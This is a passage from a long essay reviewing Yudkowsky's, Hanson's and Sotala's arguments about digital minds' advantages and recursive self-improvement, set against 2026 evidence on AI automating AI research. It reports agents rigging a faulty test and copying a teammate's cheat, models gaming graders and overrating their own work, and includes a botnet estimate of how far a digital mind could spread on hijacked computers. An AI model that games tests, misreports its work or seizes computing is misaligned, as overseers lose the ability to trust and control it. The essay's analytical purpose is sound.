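The fall from 180 to 30 percent slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the MIT Sloan School's account of the study from September 2026, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rise by 140 percent, so the fair comparison is between 140 and 30 percent. The number of lines is also a poor measure of useful work,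 since AI tools may write longer programs than people would.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the stages between writing code and releasing a product. Someone has to review the changes, merge them and decide when the product is ready, and people still did most of that. The researchers estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low. As an illustration, take a product that depends equally on code, *a*, and review, *h*, each starting at 1. With this elasticity, output is

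(½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *a* becomes infinite and *h* stays at 1, output rises to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so unlimited free code would increase software output by only 26 percent.

Review by people is a delay like the half-year of fabrication in the example above, but it need not last. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI could take over many of the steps that now hold up releases, as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Reviewing is a kind of thinking, so once programs do it, faster programs will finish it sooner, though they won't shorten the time it takes to etch a wafer.

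## The Singularity Institute's list of 2002: ten advantages of minds in general

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument assumed machine researchers who thought as well as people, only faster. His 2002 list has ten advantages, most of which concern thinking better. It takes up about two pages of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper he wrote as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute.

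Bibliographies often cite the paper as Yudkowsky (2007), because it came out that year as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*. But Yudkowsky announced the draft on a mailing list in April 2002, when the editors, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, still planned to call the book *Real AI*. So the list predates deep learning by a decade, and its hardware comparisons refer to the computers of 2002.

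A forerunner, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, was online by the summer of 2001. That August, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the project's first two milestones in *Milestones for GISAI*. First, the parts of the system had to work in isolation. Then they all had to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with the programmers working out every step in advance.

Both texts are about seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. In a 1999 message, he described an AI that rewrites its own source code, uses its new intelligence to rewrite it again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to build nanotechnology. By 2002 he put more weight on the general intelligence such an AI would need first. In February of that year he guessed that 80 percent of the effort to build a seed AI would go into general intelligence,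 10 percent into self-improvement and 10 percent into making the AI friendly. The paper calls recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

### What people had, and what programs had

Yudkowsky knew that AI had a long record of broken promises, so he began with the human side. People are flexible and generally intelligent, and the AIs of 2002 were not. He then gave four advantages that people would probably keep over any AI on foreseeable hardware:

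- The brain has far more raw computing power. If each signal at a synapse counts as one arithmetic operation, 10¹⁴ synapses firing 200 times a second perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- Neurons are naturally good at recognising and completing patterns, which a computer might have to simulate at enormous cost.
- Evolution has put more design effort into the lower levels of the brain than a programming team could.
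- Human minds have a long history, so they are "proven software".

The first three advantages have weakened a great deal. The largest supercomputers passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2013. Pattern recognition turned out to be the greatest strength of artificial neural networks. Programmers no longer have to match evolution's effort by hand, because an automatic training process adjusts billions of connection strengths. The last advantage still holds, since AI companies replace their models every few months and nobody has decades of experience with any of them.

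Yudkowsky wrote that ordinary computer programs already had four advantages over people. They can repeat a task without boredom. They can carry out long, complex tasks without the mistakes people make when they get distracted or run out of short-term memory. Their hardware takes simple steps one after another much faster than neurons do. And people can use their general intelligence to reconfigure programs completely, whereas evolution shaped people without any intelligence.

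He warned that a real AI would not necessarily inherit any of this, because it would be made of programs only in the sense that a person is made of cells. The warning has held up well. A language model runs on chips that multiply without error, yet it can get a long multiplication wrong when it works in words, and it can lose track of an instruction during a long task.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, objected to the entry on boredom. Its *Singularity and the codic cortex* opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of working code every day until he learned about loops, which repeat instructions automatically. A mind that never minded repetition would have no reason to look for the loop. On this view, any intelligent mind will be able to get bored and will respond by building a machine to do the dull part. The objection is partly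 fair, but Yudkowsky wanted a volume control on boredom, which would let a mind keep the signal and turn it down when dull work has to be done anyway.

### Attention and introspection

Yudkowsky called the ten entries advantages of "minds-in-general". Readers could then accept that a mind might have some feature without accepting that a particular project could build such a mind, or build it within fifty years. This makes the entries easier to defend but harder to test, because an AI that lacks one of the advantages doesn't refute the entry.

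One entry is the blending of deliberate and automatic thought. A computer can move its processing power from one job to another, whereas a person doing a tax return cannot use the visual cortex for the arithmetic. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI could do its routine thinking in a stripped-down form at very high speed, and could think deliberately about things that happen automatically in people, such as how a category forms. His example was a chess champion whose intuition about a position could draw on a computer search. Chess engines now do something close to this by using a neural network to judge each position in a search through millions. Language models can write and run a program in the middle of a task, but they get the result back as text, much like a person reading a calculator.

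The list also includes better introspection. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot observe their neurons or the processes that form memories and direct attention, so they cannot adjust these processes on purpose. A program can in principle read every number in its own memory. For neural networks, this access has been less useful than Yudkowsky hoped, because reading the numbers is not enough to understand what they do. When a language model describes how it reached an answer, it generates the description by the same process as the answer, and the description may be wrong. Engineers can look inside a language model far more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain, but they understand only part of what they find.

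### More hardware, and one big mind

An AI can also take on more hardware, while the human brain is limited in size and loses neurons with age. Yudkowsky illustrated this with human evolution. In the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the brain tripled relative to the body, and the prefrontal cortex doubled relative to what a primate with a brain of our size would be expected to have, which makes a sixfold increase. Moore's Law, he wrote, produces the same increase in 3.9 years at 18 months per doubling.

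The arithmetic is right. A sixfold increase is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 doublings, which take 3.9 years at 1.5 years each, more than a million times faster than evolution. At two years per doubling, they would still take only 5.2 years. But the comparison is between a volume of tissue and the amount of computing a given sum of money buys. The brain's wiring also changed as it grew, so nobody knows how much of the difference between *Australopithecus* and us came from size. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is more software than hardware.

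He also saw that an AI project need not wait for Moore's Law, since an impressive result might attract funding for a computer hundreds of times as large. This was a good forecast, as AI companies have increased the computing power behind their models mainly by spending more.

Two more entries concern the strengths of computer hardware. It can record every step it takes, save its exact state and restore it later, and calculate to very high precision. Yudkowsky listed its serial speed separately because he considered it important enough. He thought an AI might have to use much of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel capacity, but that its simple, routine thinking might still run orders of magnitude faster than its more demanding thinking. With enough hardware, he thought, all of its thinking might run substantially faster than a person's.

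Yudkowsky used the word "agglomerativity" for the ability of AIs to combine. They could share thoughts, memories and skills without putting them into words, and one AI could run several trains of thought to represent different points of view. He argued that people work in groups because nobody can build a bigger human. Six people have a fair advantage over one person, he said, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. He thought perhaps no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several AIs.

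AI companies have made the opposite choice. OpenAI, for example, ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem instead of a single enormous one. A model's size is fixed when its developers train it, so a bigger model needs another expensive training run, whereas another copy needs only an available computer. Copying has no entry of its own in Yudkowsky's list. The closest entry is "lossless serialization", the ability to write out a system's state exactly, which appears among the strengths of the hardware. Hanson had based an economic argument on copying eight years earlier.

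### What evolution got wrong

Yudkowsky used "evolutionary misoptimizations" to mean features that helped our ancestors have descendants but now conflict with what we want, such as a taste for sugar, which was useful when sugar was rare. If people could edit their own source code, he wrote, they would eat Hershey's lettuce bars and enjoy the treadmill. An AI that had not evolved as we did would not have these faults.

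An AI avoids the human misoptimizations, but its training can give it others of the same kind, and people have had far longer to get used to their own. Natural selection rewarded whatever led to more descendants, and training rewards whatever scores well. Some agents in Vaid's experiments rigged a faulty test, which earned a good score but was not what their makers wanted.

The next entry, "everything evolution just didn't think of", is a catch-all for designs that natural selection could never reach. Selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so it cannot make two changes that are harmful separately and useful together. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, leaving spare words for new amino acids. But giving a spare word a new meaning would corrupt the proteins of any complex organism wherever that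 word already occurs, unless millions of other changes happened simultaneously. A human engineer can plan such coordinated changes.

The argument shows that better designs than the brain probably exist, but not that people will find them. Modern AI also relies less on planning than Yudkowsky expected. Engineers choose the overall architecture and can redesign it freely, but training fills in the details through a long series of small adjustments, each of which has to reduce the error a little.

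### A sense for code

The list opens with new senses, and the one Yudkowsky cared about most was a sense for computer code. When someone looks at a chair, the eye supplies only points of light, from which the visual cortex finds edges, then surfaces, then the chair. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) said he meant the analogy between the visual cortex and a "codic cortex" to be exact. A codic cortex would notice small features of a program, then larger ones, but it wouldn't decide what the program should do, just as the visual cortex doesn't decide where to walk. An AI that had one might see at a glance that a stretch of code sorts a list, and a bug might look wrong to it the way a crooked picture looks wrong to us.

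Human programmers have no such sense for code. Yudkowsky compared them to a blind painter who has no visual cortex and must paint a picture one pixel at a time, and he blamed the fragility of software on this lack. He concluded that an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence. This matters for self-improvement because an AI consists of code.

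The Foresight Institute replied in a post that people are already improving their programming exponentially without touching their neurons. The post's author had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and could later do in a few lines what had once taken a box of them. People had made this progress by learning new ideas and inventing better languages, and he saw no reason why rearranging the underlying machinery should work better.

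The reply's other argument was that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine that could do it would need to be able to do everything else as well. In the 1970s, researchers in automatic programming tried to build systems that turned a written specification into a program. According to one veteran, they failed because the system could not understand the specification without general intelligence. Computers are quick at the bookkeeping in programming, but the author thought this advantage would not extend to the hard part, inventing concepts and understanding whatever the program is about. The author therefore thought it improbable that one part of a mind could be much better at programming than the rest was at everything else.

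Programming became one of the first professional skills at which AI was widely useful, as Yudkowsky predicted and the Foresight Institute doubted. But nobody designed a codic cortex. Language models learned to program by predicting text that included a lot of code, and the same network handles code and English. The veteran's diagnosis was correct, because machines learned to program from a specification only once they could understand it. Yudkowsky's explanation for why an AI would be suited to programming has held up better than his plan for giving it the skill. A language model receives a program as a sequence of symbols, just as it receives a novel, and learns which features matter.

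### Weak and strong self-improvement

The tenth entry is recursive self-enhancement, which Yudkowsky thought had no analogue in any known process. He divided every process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. Human culture improves quickly because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed much the same for 50,000 years. Evolution likewise worked on our ancestors' genes without becoming a cleverer process itself. He called such processes weakly self-improving, and distinguished them from strongly self-improving processes, in which better content makes a better improver.

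A small model shows the difference. Let *C* be the quality of the content and *I* the ability of the improver, with human ability as 1, and suppose that

d*C*/d*t* = *I* · *C*

where *t* is in years. If *I* stays at 1, *C* grows exponentially, at the same percentage rate for ever. Now let the content be the improver's own design, so that *I* = *C* and the right-hand side becomes *C*². An AI that starts at a hundredth of human ability then takes 99 years to reach the human level, and its ability becomes infinite one year later.

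These numbers aren't a forecast, and the model assumes that better minds design proportionately better minds, which was the doubtful step in Good's argument. But it explains two of Yudkowsky's less intuitive claims. He wrote that strong self-improvement could be slower than exponential growth in its early stages and faster later. A weak mind is bad at engineering, so for most of the 99 years people could improve it far more quickly than it could improve itself. This is why he put 80 percent of the effort into general intelligence.

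Yudkowsky also described how the handover might begin. Once an AI has improved one of its parts, that part depends partly on the AI's own abilities, so a later improvement to the AI may let it improve the part again. If it has worked on only a few small parts, the second round of gains will be small, and there may be no third. The process continues only if each round makes enough new improvements possible to start the next. He compared this to a row of dominoes, where the effect of tipping the first depends on how the others are arranged. He admitted that nobody knew at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast progress would be after that.

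Yudkowsky expected AI to stay at the human level only briefly. Like Chalmers later, he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence could go no higher than ours, since we are just the first species clever enough to ask the question. He also expected an AI's abilities to be so uneven that "human-equivalent" would never describe it well. That unevenness is now obvious in models that prove famous conjectures but still produce graphics and research plans that an employer would send back.

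### Four epochs

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid the vague question of whether an AI "improves itself", so he set out several scales, each divided into stages he called epochs. The table shows two of them. Its first row refers to an optimising compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes them run faster.

| Epoch | What the AI can do with code | Who drives its development |
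|---|---|---|
| First | Speeds up code without changing the method | People, with no more help than a compiler gives |
| Second | Swaps one method for another that serves the same purpose | People, while the AI improves a handful of parts |
| Third | Invents and tests new methods, using simple measures of usefulness | People supply nearly all the creativity, and the AI may do much of the work |
| Fourth | Invents a method that adds to its own intelligence and fits it into the whole system | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but people are better at it or have more time |

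Another scale ranks systems by whether their improvements run out. A compiler applies its fixed routines once and then stops. A more advanced system can find further gains, but each equal step takes exponentially more computing. A system at the next stage can always find small improvements, but only people can open up new kinds. At the last stage, some of the AI's improvements make it clever enough to see possibilities it could not see before.

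Yudkowsky pointed out that the scale in the right-hand column stops too early. The obvious next epochs are one in which the AI contributes as much as the people do and one in which it contributes more. He wrote that he left them off because the subject was generally considered taboo in AI research.

### Engelbart's tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improvement at length in late 2008, in a series of blog posts that their publisher later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

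Hanson then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience of a thousand professionals the first computer mouse most of them had seen, together with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have been so far ahead on such a general technology. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that seeing the software of 2008 would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, we should believe that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, could improve itself and take over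 the world.

Yudkowsky replied that UberTool lacks "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input or changes its structure. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. In the Institute's 2002 terms, Engelbart's group was weakly self-improving. The mouse made some of the work quicker but didn't make its users any cleverer, so the gains soon reached a fixed limit. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than a team of people with tools.

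Yudkowsky's reply defeats the comparison with Engelbart, because Engelbart could improve everything except the part that mattered most. It does not answer the objection about the thousands of small insights. An AI that can do a researcher's job still has to find them, and they may be spread across more fields and users than one project can reach. Hanson's own work on copying provides part of the answer, since a project that can run ten thousand copies of an AI researcher has something like a community of its own.

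Evidence from AI research favours Hanson's view of how insights arrive. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on different combinations of the public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the six years, better text collections cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The recipes were bundles of adjustments to the architecture, learning rate and so on, and the collections came from wider scraping and more careful filtering. These results come from runs of only 10¹⁹ operations, and companies keep their best methods secret.

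Hanson also predicted that information leaks between competitors would keep any one of them from getting far ahead. In late 2026 models from two rival companies, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch AI's capabilities index. The companies do try to prevent leaks. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers.

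### AI research on AI in 2026

Today's models do not improve themselves as Yudkowsky imagined. A seed AI rewrites its own source code, but a language model's source code is short, and its abilities are in billions of weights that neither the model nor its makers can edit with much understanding. An early version of LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI said that neural networks might have a much harder time improving themselves than a system built for the purpose. Models can help build their successors by writing the training code, running experiments and preparing the data, but each round of improvement requires a new training run.

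That loop can speed up through thought alone only if better methods, not just bigger computers, improve models. The evidence here is fairly favourable to Yudkowsky. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. But he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which methods work.

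Yudkowsky's question about the ladder can now be stated in terms of a quantity *r*, which Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *r* has a threshold at 1, like the *R* in the modern version of Good's critical size. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to more than another doubling and progress accelerates, while if it is below 1, progress fizzles out.

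Measuring *r* is awkward because many methods work better on larger training runs, and the runs have been getting larger. In an example Davidson made up, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of only 2.5 times. The lower figure is the relevant one because the stock of computers would hardly grow during an explosion. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

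Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on who does the work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The account Fortune was summarising, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". Thomas Kwa, of METR, has argued that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the progress. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and half of a researcher's time had gone on the other work, extra code could at most double the output. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the extra code is less valuable than the code people used to write.

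METR's own estimate was that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that the true share is below half. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes the work AI does. If AI doubles labour while the company's computers stay the same, progress rises by 46 percent. But when researchers can test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy twice as much computing. Progress then doubles, and only 55 percent of that doubling comes from labour. AI's share is lower still, because people also contribute to labour. The dispute is partly about credit, since on Tadepalli's account the company bought the extra computers because AI had made them worth buying.

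The systems of 2026 are therefore in the third of Yudkowsky's four epochs, with signs of the fourth. They invent and test new algorithms and have taken over a large part of the work. One reason he gave for people staying ahead was that they might have more subjective time than a slow AI. That no longer holds, because companies can now run far more hours of AI work than their staff can put in. People are still ahead because of the quality of their judgement.

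Epoch AI has measured this on its own work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the staff gave six models tasks they do themselves and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The top scores are rising fast. Three weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an average of 65 percent for the best models tested. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. Those are the creative parts of the job, which people supply in the third epoch.

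Anthropic now proposes to report regularly how much of its AI research AI performs, a measure close to Yudkowsky's scale of who drives development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* pairs that figure with measures of how well people oversee the AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios in May that he put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). That would be well past the last epoch Yudkowsky was willing to list. Kaplan thinks developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because nobody is certain how to align such systems.

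The models in Hong's study also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a more specific obstacle to self-improvement. A system that improves itself has to recognise which changes are improvements, and one that overrates its own work will keep some of the wrong changes, however many it can try. For now, the process still depends on people to grade the results by hand.

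## Kaj Sotala, 2012: four kinds of advantage

Sotala's 2012 paper is entirely about the advantages of digital minds, whereas the Singularity Institute's ten entries fill two pages of a paper about something else. Sotala, who was at the University of Helsinki and a research associate of the Institute, asked what might give digital minds more optimization power, or ability to achieve their goals, than humanity has. A mind of ordinary ability that copies itself ten thousand times gains a lot of optimization power, even though none of the copies is cleverer than the original.

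He described twelve advantages in four groups:

- Hardware: serial speed, and parallel capacity together with more memory.
- Self-improvement: better algorithms, new mental modules, and motivation that the mind can edit.
- Co-operation: copying, perfect co-operation, better communication, and the transfer of skills.
- Human handicaps: biases that come from limited computing power or false assumptions, human-centric biases, and biases that serve social ends.

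Sotala posted a draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, on LessWrong, where one reader complained of having learned nothing new from it. Most of the advantages it lists come from earlier writers, but the paper adds an account of what those advantages depend on.

### More speed and more capacity

A mind that thinks 10 percent faster than its rivals gains 36.5 days of thought over a year. Sotala concluded that such a mind would outcompete any other with the same skills and resources. This is true when only the first to finish wins, as in a race for a patent. If the work can be divided, a rival firm can make up the difference by employing eleven slower minds for every ten faster ones.

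Extra processors are more useful than Amdahl's law makes them seem. The computer scientist John Gustafson, whom Sotala also cites, noted that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger jobs, and that the extra work is mostly parallel. By Amdahl's law, if a job takes one processor an hour and nine-tenths of it is parallel, a thousand processors need just over six minutes. If each processor instead gets 54 minutes of parallel work, and the job still has six minutes of work that must run in order, the thousand processors finish in an hour what would take one processor 900 hours.

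The brain is massively parallel, so Sotala inferred that at least some of the algorithms behind general intelligence must be highly parallel too. He also cited studies that link brain size with intelligence in rats, in people and across species, and took them as a sign that more parallel capacity could make a mind more intelligent in general. The link in people is weak, with a correlation of about 0.33 in the study he cites, so brain volume accounts for about a ninth of the variation in test scores. AI companies have since found better evidence, because larger neural networks trained on more text do better at almost everything.

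Sotala expected extra parallel capacity to give digital minds a larger working memory, and language models already have something like it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, can take in a million tokens at once, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). That is about 750,000 words, which an adult would need some 52 hours to read. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at a time. The gap is smaller than these figures imply, because a model can overlook a sentence in a long text, but no person could keep even a tenth of that text in mind while writing a reply.

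### Better algorithms

To show that algorithms can matter more than hardware, Sotala cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a benchmark problem in production planning improved by a factor of about 43 million. Hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms roughly 43,000. A problem that took one minute in 2003 would have taken 82 years in 1988. It would have taken 30 days with the new computers and the old algorithms, and about 17 hours with the old computers and the new algorithms.

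People found those algorithms, and they had an unusually clear target because anyone can time two planning programs on the same problem. A mind that rewrites its own way of thinking has no such simple test. Still, there has been comparable progress elsewhere in AI. At the same rate, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 70 in six years, while the better data and recipes that Patel and Han measured in small language models multiply to a factor of about 44 over that length of time.

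### New mental modules

A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Psychologists have proposed many human modules, including ones for faces, language, number and detecting cheats. Sotala's case for designing new modules draws partly on computer science, where many problems that are impractical to solve in general can be solved quickly in special cases.

Sorting is a small example. Putting a million items in order by comparing them two at a time typically takes more than 18 million comparisons. If the items are whole-number exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can put them into 101 bins in a single pass. This method is faster because it relies on there being only 101 possible marks, which is also why it can't sort names.

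Sotala thought that a mind able to design a module for each type of problem might eventually outperform people in any field, even on hardware no better than a brain. A better module for designing modules would help it design all the others. He counted new senses as a special case of new modules, including the sense for code that Yudkowsky had described. A sense has to pick out what stays the same while appearances change. A blue cup still looks blue under yellow light, and a mind with a sense for code would recognise two differently written programs as the same calculation.

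Some biologists object that animals learn by general rules rather than specialised ones. Sotala answers, following the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, that even a rule that looks general has a limited domain. The logical rule *modus ponens*, which leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", works on any subject but only on statements in that form. This answer preserves the theory but weakens the argument that modules are efficient, because if a rule that applies to every subject still counts as a module, modules need not be specialised in the way that made the sorting program fast.

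AI has mostly moved away from specialised programs since 2012. Companies train one large network on many kinds of data, and it now translates and summarises better than most programs built for either job alone. Specialised programs still do better on problems as well defined as sorting, such as chess. Language models can use these programs as tools, but the tools remain outside the model.

### Editable motivation

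People procrastinate, get bored and burn out, and a mind that didn't would have a clear advantage. An upload could restart from a rested copy, as Shulman proposed, or edit the effects of fatigue out of its software. Sotala thought a designed AI might never get bored at all. He has turned out to be partly right. A language model uses as much computation on the thousandth form it processes as on the first, but the models that Epoch AI's staff graded tended to settle for their first attempt, which would look like laziness in a person.

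A mind with access to its own motives might also satisfy them falsely, which Sotala, like earlier writers, calls wireheading. His example is an upload that escapes the stress of its friends' deaths by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. It may then no longer want to correct the delusion. Less drastic edits are risky too, because a mind that changes its motives may become worse at pursuing its original goals.

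Sotala suggests that before changing itself, the mind could prove mathematically that the change would preserve its goals, or test modified copies of itself intensively. A reader of the draft proposed that a separate copy could decide when to reward the working copy. AI companies now do something similar when they use one model to grade another's answers during training, but the model in training may learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, including answers that only look good.

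### The botnet estimate

Sotala accepted Hanson's argument that copying would drive wages down to the cost of hardware. He also estimated how far a digital mind could spread without paying for hardware at all. A botnet is a network of other people's computers that an attacker secretly controls. Sotala worked out the capacity of a large one by comparing it with Folding@home, a project that borrows spare computing power from volunteers:

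1. Folding@home had about 290,000 active clients and reached about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.4 billion each.
2. The largest botnet in the studies he cites had 350,000 computers. At the same rate, they would reach 1.2 × 10¹⁵.
3. If personal computers became a hundred times as powerful, the botnet would reach 1.2 × 10¹⁷.
4. If one mind needs 10¹³ operations a second, the botnet could run about 12,000 copies.

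The result depends heavily on the last two steps. With another estimate Sotala cites, 10¹⁴ operations per mind, the number of copies falls to 1,200. An upload at Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate, 10¹⁸, would need eight such botnets to think at human speed. The size of the botnet also matters. Sotala mentions a study that found botnets rarely exceed a few thousand working machines, and 3,000 machines would run only about 100 copies.

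Even with his inputs, each copy would have to run on 29 home computers at once, exchanging data over ordinary internet connections while it was thinking. He also left out memory limits. Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro builds, has nearly three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of some 180 computers with 16 gigabytes apiece, so a digital mind that was good at hacking would do better to break into a data centre.

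### Co-operation, communication and borrowed skills

Sotala's entry on perfect co-operation extends Shulman's idea of superorganisms to designed AI, where losing one copy would hardly threaten the group's goals.

In his entry on communication, Sotala says people misunderstand one another because they attach slightly different meanings to the same word. Copies of a mind would have nearly the same concepts, so they would misunderstand one another less. A mind talking to strangers could simulate how various listeners would interpret a sentence, then add caveats to rule out the wrong readings.

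Skill transfer is a special case of copying, in which a mind copies only part of itself. If one mind mastered surgery and could separate that skill from the rest of itself, every other mind could have it too. In the extreme case, a whole population would draw all its skills from a few shared modules, and each mind would learn very little for itself. Bostrom had warned of this possibility in 2004, because minds that outsourced more and more of themselves to keep up with their competitors might end up no longer conscious.

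In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built language models with something like detachable skills. They added a small group of neurons to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. When a model read a text on virology, it predicted the next word with both its general neurons and the virology group, but training changed the virology group more often than the rest. Most of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in that group. Deleting the group left a model that knew about as little virology as one that had never read the texts, and its general performance hardly changed. Each of the four groups can be kept or deleted, so a single training run produces 16 different models.

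The skills could also be combined. With all four groups switched on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology group alone. The researchers compared this with LoRA, a common method of training a small add-on for an existing model. Each add-on worked well by itself, but switching on several at once made the model worse at every subject. People already share LoRA add-ons online, much as Sotala imagined minds sharing skills, but this result suggests that a model cannot gain many skills simply by combining them.

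Both kinds of module work only with the network they were made for, so only copies of the same model can share them. The experiments used models of at most five billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic, which took part in the research, had not applied the method to its own products.

### Human handicaps

The last three entries are faults in human thinking that a digital mind might not have. Some come from limited computing power. When a question is hard, people tend to answer an easier one without noticing. If someone asks how much a company will have grown in five years, they think of how fast it has grown so far and overlook reasons it might slow down. Sotala took this idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He also noted that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to some major biases, such as overconfidence, which suggests that limited computing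 power causes at least part of the problem.

Human-centric biases arise because people model every other mind on their own. They think of God or an AI as if it were human, even when an experimenter tells them not to. They also misjudge themselves. Calm people, for example, overestimate how much self-control they will have when upset. Sotala therefore expected people to be bad at predicting digital minds. Digital minds might be just as bad at predicting people at first, but if they are easy to modify, they may change faster than people can learn about them.

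The remaining biases may have evolved because they lead people to hold socially useful beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. For example, someone who sincerely expects to succeed will find it easier to win allies than someone who knows the real odds. Sotala wrote that a mind without this tendency might be far better at finding correct theories.

Sotala thought that an upload might edit these faults out and that a designed AI might never have them. Today's models are designed AIs, but they learn from text that people wrote, and they show several of the same faults. The models that Epoch AI tested rated their own work above better work by people, which resembles overconfidence. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated far more often after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, much as people tend to follow their group. These similarities don't prove a common cause.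 A person may exaggerate their work to impress others, while a model may give high scores to any text written in its own style. Anthropic's persona selection model is a theory of why modern training tends to create human-like AIs.

Human-centric bias in how people imagine machines, which Sotala listed as a human handicap, seems to have affected how a machine behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, traces some of Claude's misbehaviour to stories about AI. It suggests that when a situation falls outside Claude's safety training, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

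### Hardware growth and modifiable minds

Sotala ended with two questions that determine how much the advantages matter: how fast hardware will improve, and how easily anyone can understand and modify a mind. This table shows which advantages depend on each question. Better algorithms and editable motivation clearly belong under the second, though he did not mention them when discussing it.

| Advantage | Depends on better hardware | Depends on an easily modified mind |
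|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Yes | No |
| Parallel capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Better algorithms | No | Yes |
| New mental modules | Hardware strengthens it | Yes |
| Editable motivation | No | Yes |
| Copying | Hardware strengthens it | No |
| Perfect co-operation | No | Yes |
| Better communication | Hardware strengthens it | Yes |
| Transfer of skills | No | Yes |
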